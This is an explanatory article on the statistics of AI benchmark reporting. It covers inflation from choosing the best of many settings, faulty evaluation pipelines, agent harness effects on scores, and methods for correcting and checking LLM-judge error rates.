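A developer who tries ten settings and publishes the best result will usually publish a score that is too high, even if all ten settings are equally good. Chance moves each result up or down a little, and picking the highest means picking the luckiest. In the constructed example, the score on the same 400 tasks varies from run to run with a standard error of about 1.25 points. If the true score is 57.0% under every setting and the results follow a bell curve, the highest of several independent results will on average be too high by this much:

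| Settings tried | Standard errors above the true score | Expected excess |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.7 points |
| 5 | 1.16 | 1.5 points |
| 10 | 1.54 | 1.9 points |
| 20 | 1.87 | 2.3 points |

With 100 tasks instead of 400, the excess would be twice as large. An ordinary interval around the winning score doesn't correct for this, because the formula leaves out the results the developer threw away.

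Even when the difference between settings is real, the best setting may suit only these particular items. An extreme example comes from ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of puzzle games in which the player has to work out the rules and the goal without instructions. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reports that Claude Opus 4.6, using a hand-crafted harness, scored 97.1% on a game that the harness's builders knew and 0% on an unfamiliar one.

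Evaluators can avoid inflating a score by choosing the setting on one set of items and reporting the score on another. With 400 tasks, the evaluator could use 100 to compare settings and then run the best one once on the other 300. This widens the interval but removes the inflation that comes from picking the highest-scoring setting. When several systems are compared, each should get the same number of tries, or the ranking will partly reflect how much each developer searched for a good setting.

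Readers can rarely see how many settings a developer tried. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that OpenAI changed five figures in its GPT-6 Astra launch post after publishing it. One of them, a cybersecurity score for the older GPT-5.6 Sol, rose from 5.5% to 11.5%, and the higher figure came from a reasoning level that customers can't buy. Two Stanford researchers use "benchmaxxing" to mean rerunning evaluations under different conditions until the number improves. Vincent Sunn Chen of Snorkel AI gave a more innocent explanation, that configurations and harnesses routinely change in the last hours before a launch. He suggested that companies state what changed whenever they revise a published score, which would help in either case.

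### Broken settings and reasonable alternatives

Some settings lower a score by stopping the model from answering. RedSage-Bench ends a response at the first line break. Qwen3.6 reasons before it answers, and the first line break came in that reasoning, so its outputs were empty. Berriche and colleagues let the model write to the end, gave it enough tokens to finish reasoning, and removed the reasoning before extracting the answer. Together, these three changes raised the score by 85.9 points.

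The five-token limit in SecEval, which cut GPT-5.4's score from 81.4% to 0.3%, is another fault of this kind. The CyberMetric prompt had a similar fault, a placeholder that showed models where to put their answer. Four of the ten models misread it. One copied it into its response, and two returned mostly empty responses. Removing the placeholder restored valid answers for all four.

The line-break rule and the token limit each affected only one of the ten models. An evaluator who tested either setting on any of the other nine would have concluded that it was harmless. Reading a few dozen raw outputs from every model before computing scores takes little effort and can reveal such faults.

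A sensitivity range should include only *reasonable alternatives*, meaning settings that someone could defend after seeing the outputs they produce. It should exclude results caused by faults. A range of 0.3% to 81.4% for GPT-5.4 would suggest great uncertainty about the model's ability, even though the lower figure came from a broken test. The evaluator should fix the fault, rerun the test and mention the repair. A short time limit that cuts off many answers could be a fault or a reasonable alternative, depending on whether users face the same limit.

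The CyberMetric paper specifies random sampling at temperature 1.0, but the released script always takes the most probable word. Either setting is defensible, but the paper and the script should agree. For the model Primus-Merged, the two settings gave scores 40 points apart, and 274 of the 500 answers changed between right and wrong. This implies that roughly 237 changed in one direction and 37 in the other. Berriche and colleagues attribute most of the gap to whether the model followed the answer format, and only a little to knowledge.

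Choosing a different reasonable setting can also reverse which model scores higher. On RedSage-Bench, Gemma-4 scored 45.7% and Qwen3.6 scored 85.9% when the evaluators extracted answers from the models' written responses. When they used the probabilities that the models assigned to the options, Gemma-4 scored 86.6% and Qwen3.6 scored 59.2%. Neither method is better in general, so anyone who claims that one of these models knows more about security has to name the method.

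To see how much such choices matter for rankings overall, Berriche and colleagues ran every model under each benchmark's original pipeline and again under their standardised one. They measured the agreement between the two rankings with Spearman's $\rho$, which is 1 for identical orders, about 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for exact opposites. With $n$ models and a shift of $d_i$ places for model $i$, it is

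$$\rho=1-\frac{6\sum d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

On MMLU-CS, a set of 100 computer security questions, the squared shifts in rank of the ten models add up to 242. This gives $\rho=1-1452/990=-0.47$, so the standardised ranking was closer to the reverse of the original ranking than to the original itself. All four specialised security models fell by three to seven places. On SecEval $\rho$ was 0.03, and on the other six benchmarks it was between 0.42 and 0.73. Every model except GPT-5.4 moved by at least three places on at least one benchmark. Resampling the questions almost never changed the direction of the larger shifts, so the choice of questions doesn't explain them. But the standardised pipeline both repaired faults and chose between reasonable alternatives, so these figures don't show how much of the reshuffling came from each.

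### Prompt changes compared with reruns

*Noise Floor Audit for Agent Benchmarks* (Chen, Qian and colleagues, 2026) measured how far a score moves when every setting works and only the prompt's wording changes. It used 150 items from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, where a model has to turn a request into a correctly formed call to a software function. Two Llama models, with 8 and 70 billion parameters, and Gemini 3.5 Flash each attempted all items ten times at temperature zero with the original prompt, and five times with each of four variants. The variants removed surplus spaces, put labels around the request, added a general instruction to use the tools, or added an instruction to answer with a function call.

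Reruns changed the results very little. Over ten runs, only one item changed its result for the small Llama model, three for the large one and four for Gemini. Chen and colleagues report that prompt changes moved results about 58, 11 and 16 times as much as reruns did for these three models, respectively.

These ratios exaggerate the difference, because they divide two different kinds of spread. The figure for prompts is the standard deviation of changes on single items. The figure for reruns is the standard deviation of changes in the whole score, which is an average over 150 items and therefore varies much less. A fairer comparison uses the share of items on which two runs disagree. Results are 0 or 1, so their squared difference is 1 when they disagree and 0 otherwise. For two reruns with pass rate $p$ and correlation $r$, the average squared difference is

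$$2p(1-p)(1-r)$$

For two prompts, squaring the published standard deviation gives approximately the same quantity. The published figures then imply:

| Model | Published ratio | Items on which two prompts disagree | Items on which two reruns disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 8 billion | 58 | 2.7% | 0.1% |
| Llama, 70 billion | 11 | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 16 | 3.4% | 1.3% |

As ratios of standard deviations, these are roughly 5, 1 and 1.7. Rewording the prompt had a clear effect on the small Llama model, a modest one on Gemini and none beyond chance on the large Llama model. No model's average accuracy differed by more than about 2 points between variants, because the items each model gained and lost nearly cancelled out. Someone who reports only the overall score could therefore ignore rewordings this mild, but anyone counting regressions item by item should keep the prompt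 identical, or some of the losses will come from the new wording.

Epoch AI varied both the prompt and the temperature on GPQA Diamond, using gpt-oss at high reasoning effort. Average scores ranged from 74% to 80%, but the differences were not statistically significant with only 198 questions, and scores varied by a similar amount when the settings stayed the same. This doesn't show that the settings are equivalent. If each question is run once per setting and two settings give different results on 15% of questions, a 198-question test can reliably detect only a difference of about 7.7 points, so it would often miss a real effect of 4 or 5 points. Publishing only the 80% would still be wrong, because the settings may be equally good and that one may have scored highest by chance.

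### Effort, attempts and harnesses for agents

Epoch AI considers the prompt a minor factor for modern reasoning models on simple benchmarks. It considers the harness the largest factor that evaluators control on agent benchmarks. On SWE-bench Verified, switching the harness changed results by up to 11% for GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking.

Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2026), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, studied harnesses and reasoning effort together. They ran nine models on nine benchmarks in coding, web navigation, science and customer service. The 21,730 runs cost about $40,000. In 36 cases, they could compare lower and higher reasoning effort for the same model, harness and benchmark. Accuracy was equal or lower at the higher effort in 21 of them.

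According to the paper's abstract, higher effort reduced accuracy in most cases, but that is too strong because the 21 include ties. If effort had no effect, about half of the comparisons would go each way by chance, and 21 of 36 is close to that. The result is good evidence that more effort didn't reliably help these agents, but weak evidence that it hurt them. The models date from 2025, and "high" effort for the Claude models meant only 4,096 tokens of reasoning. OpenAI doesn't publish the budgets behind its effort levels, so "high" may mean very different amounts of reasoning for different developers' models.

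The best harness depended on the model. On Online Mind2Web, a web navigation benchmark, Claude models did better with the Browser-Use harness and OpenAI models did better with SeeAct. Claude Sonnet 4 with Browser-Use cost $1,577 to run and GPT-5 with SeeAct cost $171, but their accuracies were only two percentage points apart. Harnesses built for a specific benchmark beat a general-purpose harness in 9 of 12 comparisons on a benchmark about reproducing scientific papers, and in 11 of 12 on a small version of SWE-bench Verified.

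Agent harnesses can be faulty too. Kapoor and colleagues discarded one because its prompt contained examples from the benchmark. In another case, the instructions for AssistantBench, which tests web research, were to return nothing if no answer could be found, but the harness's instructions were to return an answer and mark it as unsuccessful. Models sometimes returned an explanation of their failure, which the grader treated as an answer. Another AssistantBench instruction, not to guess, lowered the accuracy of some models, such as Claude Opus 4.1, which gave no answer even after finding the right information. That instruction is reasonable for a benchmark meant to reward caution, though, so removing it would create an alternative version rather than fix a fault.

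Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Fail*, used a *crossed design*, in which every model runs in every harness. They combined four models with four harnesses, kept the tasks, tool permissions and resource limits the same, and ran each task four times. The table shows part of their results on 45 SWE-bench tasks:

| Model | Harness | Average of four attempts | Best of four attempts |
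|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash Preview | Codex CLI | 36.1% | 46.7% |
| MiniMax M3 | Codex CLI | 30.6% | 55.6% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash Preview | OpenCode | 32.2% | 42.2% |
| MiniMax M3 | OpenCode | 62.8% | 82.2% |

On average, DeepSeek leads MiniMax by about 6 points with Codex CLI, while MiniMax leads by about 31 with OpenCode. A 6-point lead on 45 tasks could easily be chance, so the reversal is uncertain. MiniMax's advantage much more clearly depends on the harness, since it changed by 36 points. The result also depends on how attempts are counted. With Codex CLI, MiniMax is behind when its four attempts are averaged but 9 points ahead when one success in four is enough.

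Zhang and colleagues also recorded how often a run ended normally with output the grader could read. This was a poor sign of whether a harness suits a model, because a harness can run without errors and still prevent the model from doing the work. On ClawMark, a benchmark of office work spread over several days, the model Kimi K2.7 finished every run properly with Codex CLI but scored 12.0, whereas with OpenCode it finished only 88% of runs properly but scored 70.4.

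### One harness for all, or the best one for each

The choice of harness made an unusually large difference to GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 in September 2026. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, from ARC Prize, the non-profit that runs the benchmark, gives results for two harnesses. The *Standard harness* gives every developer's model the same minimal interface and lets the model decide which notes to carry forward. The *Provider Adapter harness* uses features that the model's developer designed. For Astra, it preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long conversations (compaction).

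| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

The headline scores, 62.7% and 99.9%, are the best in each column, and they differ in effort as well as harness. With both harnesses at maximum effort, the gap is 35.9 points. The effect of effort also depends strongly on the harness. Going from no reasoning to maximum effort adds 27.5 points in the Standard harness but 1.9 in the other, partly because the other starts at 96.7% and has little room to rise.

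ARC Prize bases each score on a single run, so small differences within a column, such as 98.4% against 98.6%, aren't meaningful. Its testing policy limits the cost of a run to $10,000, but all twelve Astra runs cost more, from about $17,000 to $50,000. Readers should therefore check the test conditions reported with the results rather than rely on a general policy.

An earlier OpenAI experiment helps explain why memory matters so much. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) compared the official harness of the time with one that retained the model's reasoning and used compaction. The official harness deleted the private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages once the history exceeded 175,000 characters, so GPT-5.6 Sol had to work out the game afresh at each move. With the two settings, its score on the public games rose from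 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote a sixth as many tokens. Forgetting lowers the score because the benchmark penalises extra moves. According to The Decoder, the score for a level is the ratio of human moves to model moves, squared and capped at 1, so a model that needs twice as many moves as the human baseline gets 25%. OpenAI had an interest in this result, but ARC Prize's own tests of Astra later pointed in the same direction.

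ARC Prize argues for keeping the Standard harness because a shared interface gives a consistent comparison across developers, and because a truly general AI should be able to solve the games under those conditions. When two models' scores differ in that harness, the harness can't be the only reason, but it may not suit both models equally well. A model trained to rely on its earlier reasoning loses more when the harness deletes that reasoning. The Standard score therefore compares models only within that harness, and their order might differ in another, as it may have for DeepSeek and MiniMax.

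The tuned harness has the advantage of showing what the whole system can do. OpenAI uses retained reasoning and compaction in its own products, so the 99.9% is closer to what a customer with those features would get on such games. But nobody can tell how much of a lead comes from the model and how much from the software around it. Tuning also makes the selection problem described above more likely, particularly if the developer adjusts the harness after looking at the benchmark.

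According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, considers tuning acceptable if it uses general settings that are available to all users of a developer's interface and were not developed for ARC-AGI-3. He rejects harnesses built for the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format. Developers will then use different settings, which he considers tolerable if they report the settings and the cost clearly.

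Comparing scores from two different harnesses doesn't show how the models compare under either one. Many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, but Astra's score came from the Provider Adapter harness and Sol's from the Standard harness. TNW also published this comparison, then corrected it to 62.7% against 7.8%. The improvement is still very large, and a change of harness can't explain it.

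## Report the judge, its prompt and its errors

In the constructed example, software tests decided whether each run passed. For free-text answers, a judge often replaces the tests. The judge's version, prompt and settings can change the score, just as the tested system's settings can. A judge also makes mistakes, which an ordinary interval does not account for.

### What to publish about the judge

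Published work often leaves out the details of the judge. Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, audited papers from 2024 to 2026 that compared systems with a judge. About 91% named the judge model, but only 39% gave its version and 20% stated whether the evaluation had more than one run. Anyone who wants to repeat or check a judged score needs at least this:

| Part | What to report |
|---|---|
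| Model | The exact version, and the company whose servers run it |
| Judge prompt | The full text, with the grading criteria, the scale and any worked examples |
| Settings | Temperature, reasoning effort, token limit and output format |
| Material to grade | Whether the judge receives the question, a reference answer, the whole transcript or only the final message |
| Order | For comparisons of two answers, which one comes first, and whether the evaluator also swapped them |
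| Unreadable verdicts | How many there were, and the rule for handling them |
| Reruns | How many times the judge graded each output, and how the evaluator combined the verdicts |
| Human labels | Who labelled which outputs, and how often the judge agreed, for each system |

Unreadable verdicts can be common. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (Ayyagari, 2026) describes a pilot study in which about 24% of the verdicts from the judge Gemini 2.5 Pro were unreadable. Some of the judge's explanations reached the token limit before the verdict was complete. Ayyagari then required output in a fixed structure with a separate field for the verdict, which eliminated almost all of these failures. An unreadable verdict is the grader's error, so it shouldn't count against the tested system the way an unreadable answer usually does. The evaluator should repeat the request and, if that fails, either ask a person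 to grade the output or exclude it and report the number of exclusions.

A single figure for agreement with humans isn't enough to interpret a score. Suppose that people label 200 outputs, of which 100 are real passes and 100 are real failures, and that the judge grades the same outputs:

| | Judge says pass | Judge says fail |
|---|---|---|
| Human says pass | 95 | 5 |
| Human says fail | 20 | 80 |

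The judge agrees with the humans on 175 of 200 outputs (87.5%). Its *true positive rate* (TPR), the share of real passes that it marks as passes, is 95%. Its *false positive rate* (FPR), the share of real failures that it marks as passes, is 20%. The judge is lenient, which readers couldn't tell from the agreement rate alone.

### From the observed rate to the true rate

Suppose that this judge had graded all 400 runs in the constructed example and marked 228 of them as passes. Let $\theta$ be the true pass rate and $o$ the observed one. The judge passes a share TPR of the runs that really succeeded and a share FPR of those that really failed, so on average

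$$o=\text{TPR}\times\theta+\text{FPR}\times(1-\theta)$$

Solving for the true rate gives

$$\theta=\frac{o-\text{FPR}}{\text{TPR}-\text{FPR}}=\frac{0.57-0.20}{0.95-0.20}=49.3\%$$

In other words, about 197 runs really succeeded. The judge passed about 187 of them, along with about 41 of the 203 failures, which makes 228. (If the software had failed the 20 empty runs before the judge received anything, the correction would apply only to the other 380. It would turn their 60.0% into 53.3%, or 50.7% of all 400.)

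The same judge can make one system look better and another look worse. With these error rates, it overstates true pass rates below 80%, where wrong passes outnumber wrong failures, and understates those above 80%. The distortion is worst for rare events, which matters in safety benchmarks. If 2% of a system's answers are harmful, and the judge flags 90% of harmful answers and 5% of harmless ones, the observed rate is 6.7%, more than three times the true rate, even though the judge is right about 95% of the time.

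The correction dates from a 1978 method for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply it to judges and add an interval. The interval has to be wider than the ordinary one, because the evaluator knows the two error rates only from a limited number of human labels. With $n$ graded runs, $m_1$ labelled passes and $m_0$ labelled failures, the standard error is approximately

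$$\frac{1}{\text{TPR}-\text{FPR}}\sqrt{\frac{o(1-o)}{n}+\theta^2\,\frac{\text{TPR}(1-\text{TPR})}{m_1}+(1-\theta)^2\,\frac{\text{FPR}(1-\text{FPR})}{m_0}}$$

In the example, the three terms under the root are 0.00061 from the choice of runs, 0.00012 from the uncertain TPR and 0.00041 from the uncertain FPR. Dividing by TPR − FPR, here 0.75, makes the error a third larger, so the standard error is 4.5 points and the interval is about 40% to 58%. The small-sample adjustments that Lee and colleagues recommend hardly change this interval. The uncorrected interval of 52% to 62% doesn't contain the corrected estimate of 49.3%.

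Lee and colleagues checked the method in simulations with 1,000 judged answers and 200 human labels. The corrected interval contained the true value about 95% of the time. The uncorrected interval almost never did, except near the point where the two kinds of mistake cancel. They also tested the method on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two chatbot answers. For six models, the 95% intervals contained the human win rate in 95% to 99% of random splits of the data, but the intervals were 18 to 27 percentage points wide.

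### How to use the human labels

An evaluator could also skip the judge and have people grade 200 random runs, which takes the same number of human labels. In the constructed example, this would be more precise, with a margin of 6.9 points compared with 8.8 for the corrected judge score. With these error rates, the judge would have to grade about 1,400 runs before its corrected score was more precise than human grading alone.

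Some judges can't reach that point however many outputs they grade. The formulas in Lee and colleagues imply that a judge with the same accuracy on real passes and real failures must be at least about 85% accurate to give a narrower interval than human grading. At 90%, the judge can help only if the true rate is between about 17% and 83%. In one set of Chatbot Arena comparisons, none of the seven judges they tested was good enough, though Claude Opus 4.6 came close. On AlpacaEval, which is easier to judge, the smaller GPT-4.1-mini was good enough.

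The simple correction wastes information, because it uses human labels only to learn about the judge. If people label a random sample of the system's own runs, the labels also show directly how often the system passes. *Prediction-powered inference* uses both kinds of information. A common version, PPI++, estimates the true rate as

$$\hat\theta=\bar Y+\lambda\,(\hat o_{\text{rest}}-\hat o_{\text{labelled}})$$

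Here $\bar Y$ is the pass rate according to the human labels, and the bracket is the judge's pass rate on the remaining runs minus its pass rate on the labelled ones. If the judge passes a larger share of the remaining runs, they were probably a little easier, and the estimate goes up. The weight $\lambda$ is close to zero for a poor judge, so the estimate relies almost entirely on the human labels.

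For the constructed example, the three ways to use 200 labels compare as follows:

| Method | 95% margin |
|---|---|
| Judge grades 400 runs; the labels, from separate outputs, only correct for its errors | ± 8.8 points |
| People grade 200 random runs; no judge | ± 6.9 points |
| People grade a random 200 of the 400 runs, the judge grades all 400, and PPI++ combines them | ± 5.9 points |

The last figure comes from a large-sample formula in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026), which also proposes a method for when human labels are scarce. This method looks for the true rate, TPR and FPR that together make the human and judge verdicts most probable, while keeping the TPR and FPR within set bounds. By default, the bounds are 75% intervals calculated from the human labels. For the judge in the example, they would be roughly 91% to 97% for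 the TPR and 16% to 25% for the FPR.

The bounds rule out implausible error rates that a small sample might produce by chance. They introduce some bias if the real error rates lie outside them. If the bounds are fixed and wrong, more data won't remove that bias, so the method is most useful when labels are few. On data about toxic comments and unsafe chatbot answers, it lowered the mean squared error by up to 9%. A version that estimates separate error rates for cases where the judge is more or less confident lowered it by up to about 30%. These figures correspond to reductions of about 5% and 16% in the typical size of the error, which are useful but smaller than an evaluator would get by doubling the number of labels.

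### Equal accuracy, unequal scores

When an evaluation compares two systems, it is tempting to hope that the judge's mistakes affect both equally and cancel out. Chouldechova and colleagues construct a case where they don't. Two systems both have a true rate of 50%, and the judge is 80% accurate on each, but their expected scores are 46% and 60%. The figures imply these verdicts per 100 outputs:

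| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Real events | 50 | 50 |
| Real events the judge misses | 12 | 5 |
| Non-events it counts as events | 8 | 15 |
| Wrong verdicts in total | 20 | 20 |
| Score | 46% | 60% |

The judge's accuracy counts both kinds of mistake together, but accepting a wrong answer raises a system's score while rejecting a correct one lowers it. If system B's answers sound more confident, for example, the judge could accept more of its wrong ones.

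The evaluator can correct each score with that system's own error rates and get 50% for both. Using one set of error rates for both systems makes the comparison worse. With the average of the two (a TPR of 83% and an FPR of 23%), the corrected scores are 38.3% and 61.7%, so a false gap of 14 points grows to 23. The correction divides by TPR − FPR, which is 0.6 here, so it enlarges any remaining error.

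Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found the same problem with real models. The study compared Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B on the biology questions of MMLU-Pro, a benchmark with known answers. Gemma was really 4.8 points better. With Mistral Large as the judge, the estimates of Gemma's lead were:

| Method | Estimated lead | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Raw judge scores | −12.7 points | −17.3 to −7.9 |
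| Correction with shared error rates | −33.0 points | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Correction with separate error rates | −0.2 points | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| PPI++ with separate labels | +14.9 points | +5.9 to +23.7 |

The raw scores and the shared correction both put the wrong model ahead, with intervals that exclude zero, because the judge was very poor. Its TPR − FPR was 0.38 for Qwen's answers and only 0.09 for Gemma's, so it could barely tell Gemma's right answers from the wrong ones. Using separate error rates for each model avoided a confident mistake but gave an interval too wide to use. PPI++ put the right model ahead but overstated the lead.

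Fiedler recommends reporting TPR − FPR for each system, and the difference between systems, with intervals. A low value or a large difference is a warning, but similar values don't rule out a problem. In the case from Chouldechova and colleagues, TPR − FPR is exactly 0.6 for both systems, so evaluators should also compare TPR and FPR separately. On MMLU-Pro's mathematics questions, the two models were almost equally good and the warning signs were mild, but the shared correction still gave Qwen a lead of 8.9 points, with an interval that excluded zero.

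This result is compatible with Lee and colleagues' finding that their correction still works when the labelled outputs have a different pass rate from the tested ones, while PPI++ becomes biased. Lee and colleagues assume that only the pass rate changes and the judge's error rates stay the same, as when an evaluator reuses old labels for the same kind of output, whereas Fiedler considers error rates that differ between systems. Labelling a random sample of each system's current outputs avoids both problems. For two systems, this needs twice as many labels as sharing one set, but without them the evaluator can't check whether it is acceptable to assume shared error rates.

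### Rewording the judge prompt

Error rates measured with one judge prompt may not apply to another. Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026), in *JudgeSense*, measured how often a judge changes its verdict when only the wording of its instructions changes. One pair of instructions, for instance, asks whether a statement is "factually correct" or whether it is "accurate". Their benchmark has 880 items from existing collections with human labels, in four tasks:

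- *Factuality* (250 items): whether a statement is true.
- *Coherence* (250 items): how well a summary holds together, from 1 to 5.
- *Relevance* (250 items): which of two passages better answers a query.
- *Preference* (130 items): which of two chatbot answers is better.

Judges sometimes change their verdicts even when nothing in the request changes. To separate this from the effect of wording, Bellibatlu and colleagues also repeated the identical request and measured how much lower a judge's agreement with itself was when the wording changed. Claude Haiku's coherence ratings, for example, matched 99.8% of the time when the request was identical and 79.2% when it was reworded, a drop of 20.6 points. They tested 25 judges and left out results where a judge agreed with itself less than 90% of the time on identical requests, because rewording could then lower its agreement only a little.

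The averages below are in percentage points. The standard errors treat judges from the same vendor as related:

| Task | Change in agreement | Standard error | Clearly more than 2 points? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | −18.1 | 2.6 | Yes |
| Factuality | −5.7 | 1.2 | Yes |
| Preference | −4.5 | 1.2 | Not established |
| Relevance | −3.4 | 1.0 | Not established |

The last column depends on whether judges are grouped by vendor. The 25 judges come from eight vendors, one of which supplied seven, and models from the same vendor tend to share training data and methods. If each judge counted as independent evidence, the standard errors would be smaller by a factor of 1.4 to 1.6, and all four effects would clearly exceed 2 points. With judges grouped by vendor, all four effects still differ significantly from zero, but only coherence and factuality clear the 2-point threshold. Bellibatlu and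 colleagues chose that threshold after they had results from the first judge. An earlier version of their study used three judges, all from Anthropic, and concluded that the task matters more than the judge. They withdrew this conclusion because it didn't hold across more vendors.

The loss is larger for coherence partly because the judge has five ratings to choose from. When Bellibatlu and colleagues merged the ratings into high (4 or 5) and low (1 to 3), the loss fell from 18.1 to 7.4 points, not far above the 5.7 for factuality. Most disagreements were between neighbouring ratings. If the only thing to report is whether an answer is acceptable, a yes-or-no question gives steadier verdicts than a five-point scale.

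As with rewordings of the tested system's prompt, changes in opposite directions can cancel out, so the average score may move by much less than 18 points. The study includes no OpenAI models, and nobody independently checked that the instructions in each pair mean the same thing, so small differences in meaning could explain some of the lost agreement.

The software around the judge also affects these results. When Claude Haiku graded the items inside an agent harness, in batches of 50, its loss on coherence shrank from 20.6 to 12.4 points, but its agreement with itself on identical requests fell from 99.8% to 68.4%. The smaller loss is therefore not clear evidence of improvement. An evaluator should measure the judge's stability in the same harness that produces the scores, and report agreement on identical requests next to any figure for prompt sensitivity.

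### Repeating the same request

Many evaluators fix the judge's version and set its temperature to zero, and expect the same verdict every time. Ayyagari tested this with four judges on one cloud platform. They graded stored answers from ten models on three benchmarks, ten times each with nothing changed. (One judge completed only two of the benchmarks.) On two of them, Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2, the judge compares each model's answer with a fixed reference model's answer. The *flip rate* is the chance that two runs give different verdicts on the same comparison:

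| Judge | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.13% | 0.24% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.57% | – |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.94% | 5.29% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5.16% | 9.71% |

Across repeated runs on Arena-Hard, Gemini gave the same verdict every time on 87.5% of comparisons. On the other 12.5%, two runs disagreed about 40% of the time.

The effect on overall results was much smaller. With Gemini as the judge, the same models made up the top three and the top five in all ten runs. But with Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the judge, the top three on Arena-Hard differed in more than half of the pairs of runs. If a judge with Gemini's flip rate graded the 400 runs in the constructed example, its instability would give the score a standard error of about 0.8 points, compared with 2.5 points from the choice of tasks. Ayyagari likewise found that many neighbouring models in the rankings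 were too close to separate, mainly because there were too few prompts.

Ayyagari proposes rerunning each judge at least five times and publishing the flip rate and interval. Five reruns will do little to narrow the interval around the score, but they are worth doing because flip rates vary too much between judges to assume one in advance. A judge with a low flip rate is consistent, but it may still make the same mistake every time.

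Reruns are useful only if the judge grades the output again. Anand found that 99.8% of repeated requests initially returned exact copies of earlier responses, because the service between the evaluator and the models had stored them. Without the response identifiers that exposed the copies, the judges would have looked almost perfectly stable.

Changing the judge affected rankings more than rerunning the same judge. Ayyagari listed 15 expected results, such as a newer model beating its predecessor. Twelve held in every run with Gemini as the judge, but only eight held in every run with every judge. On Arena-Hard, Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked above Qwen3-235B only when Gemini 2.5 Pro was the judge. This could be a bias towards its own answers, but a length limit had cut off some answers, and the judges may have treated the cut-off answers differently.

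### Why more items don't remove one judge's error

Suppose that a judge gives one system slightly higher scores than other judges would, perhaps because it rewards that system's style. The same thing happens on the next thousand items, so a larger benchmark only measures the distorted score more precisely. Anand expresses this by splitting up the error variance in comparisons between systems:

$$\frac{V_{\text{item}}}{N}+\frac{V_{\text{judge}}}{K}+\frac{V_{\text{both}}}{NK}+\frac{V_{\text{rerun}}}{NKR}$$

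Here $N$ is the number of items, $K$ the number of judges and $R$ the number of times each judge grades an output. $V_{\text{item}}$ is the variance from some systems doing better on some items, and $V_{\text{judge}}$ is the variance from some judges scoring some systems higher than other judges do. $V_{\text{both}}$ covers effects specific to a particular combination of system, item and judge, and $V_{\text{rerun}}$ covers changes between reruns. Adding items shrinks every term except $V_{\text{judge}}/K$. With one judge, all of $V_{\text{judge}}$ remains, however many items or reruns there are. A judge that is equally strict with every system adds nothing to $V_{\text{judge}}$, because its strictness doesn't change the differences between the systems' scores.

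To measure these terms, Anand collected about 350,000 verdicts from nine judges, who rated answers from 0 to 5. *Reliability* here means the share of the variance in systems' average scores that reflects real differences between the systems, and a common target is 0.8. The table shows the highest reliability that one judge could reach with unlimited items, and how many judges it would take to reach 0.8 with 30 items and three reruns:

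| Benchmark | Limit with one judge (six current judges) | Judges needed | Limit with one judge (all nine) | Judges needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 0.80 | 5 | 0.60 | 25 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 0.83 | 3 | 0.71 | 7 |
| Arena-Hard | 0.92 | 1 | 0.79 | 2 |

The full panel includes a deliberately weak judge and an outdated one, so the six current judges better represent what an evaluator would use today. When only these six are counted, a single judge is good enough on Arena-Hard. On MT-Bench, the unrounded limit is 0.798, just under the target, but its interval of 0.68 to 0.87 includes the target.

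The grading method made more difference than the number of judges. Anand's general rating instructions gave worse results on MT-Bench than the benchmark's own prompt, which uses a 10-point scale and supplies reference answers for some categories. With the same systems, items and judges, switching to the benchmark's method cut the number of judges needed from 18 to 3. Asking judges which of two answers was better almost removed the problem, with a limit of 0.986 for a single judge, though this test covered only 11 systems. However, a system's win rate was 8.6 points higher when its answer came first, so the evaluator has to run every comparison in both orders.

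Reliability in this sense measures agreement with the panel's average. If every judge overrates long answers, adding judges makes the result more reliable without making it more accurate. Only an outside standard, such as human labels, can reveal an error that all the judges share.

### A minimum protocol and its cost

For a system with 400 runs, a reasonable minimum is:

1. Before grading, fix the judge's version, prompt, output format and rule for unreadable verdicts.
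2. Grade every run five times, check that the responses aren't stored copies, and report the flip rate.
3. Grade every run once with a reworded judge prompt, and once with a judge from another vendor.
4. Have people label 200 random runs of each system, without showing them the judge's verdicts.
5. Publish the raw score, the corrected score with its interval, and the four counts of human and judge verdicts for each system.

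If the score uses the majority of five verdicts, the report should give the TPR and FPR of the majority verdict, because a single verdict may have different error rates.

Steps 2 and 3 take 2,000 + 400 + 400 = 2,800 judge calls per system. Ayyagari's two pilot studies made about 3,700 judge calls for roughly $33, or 0.9 cents each. At that price, the judge costs about $25 per system, although long agent transcripts would cost far more. The human labels are the larger expense. At an assumed three minutes each, 200 labels take ten hours, or twenty if two people label every run to check their agreement. Comparing two systems doubles both the money and the time.

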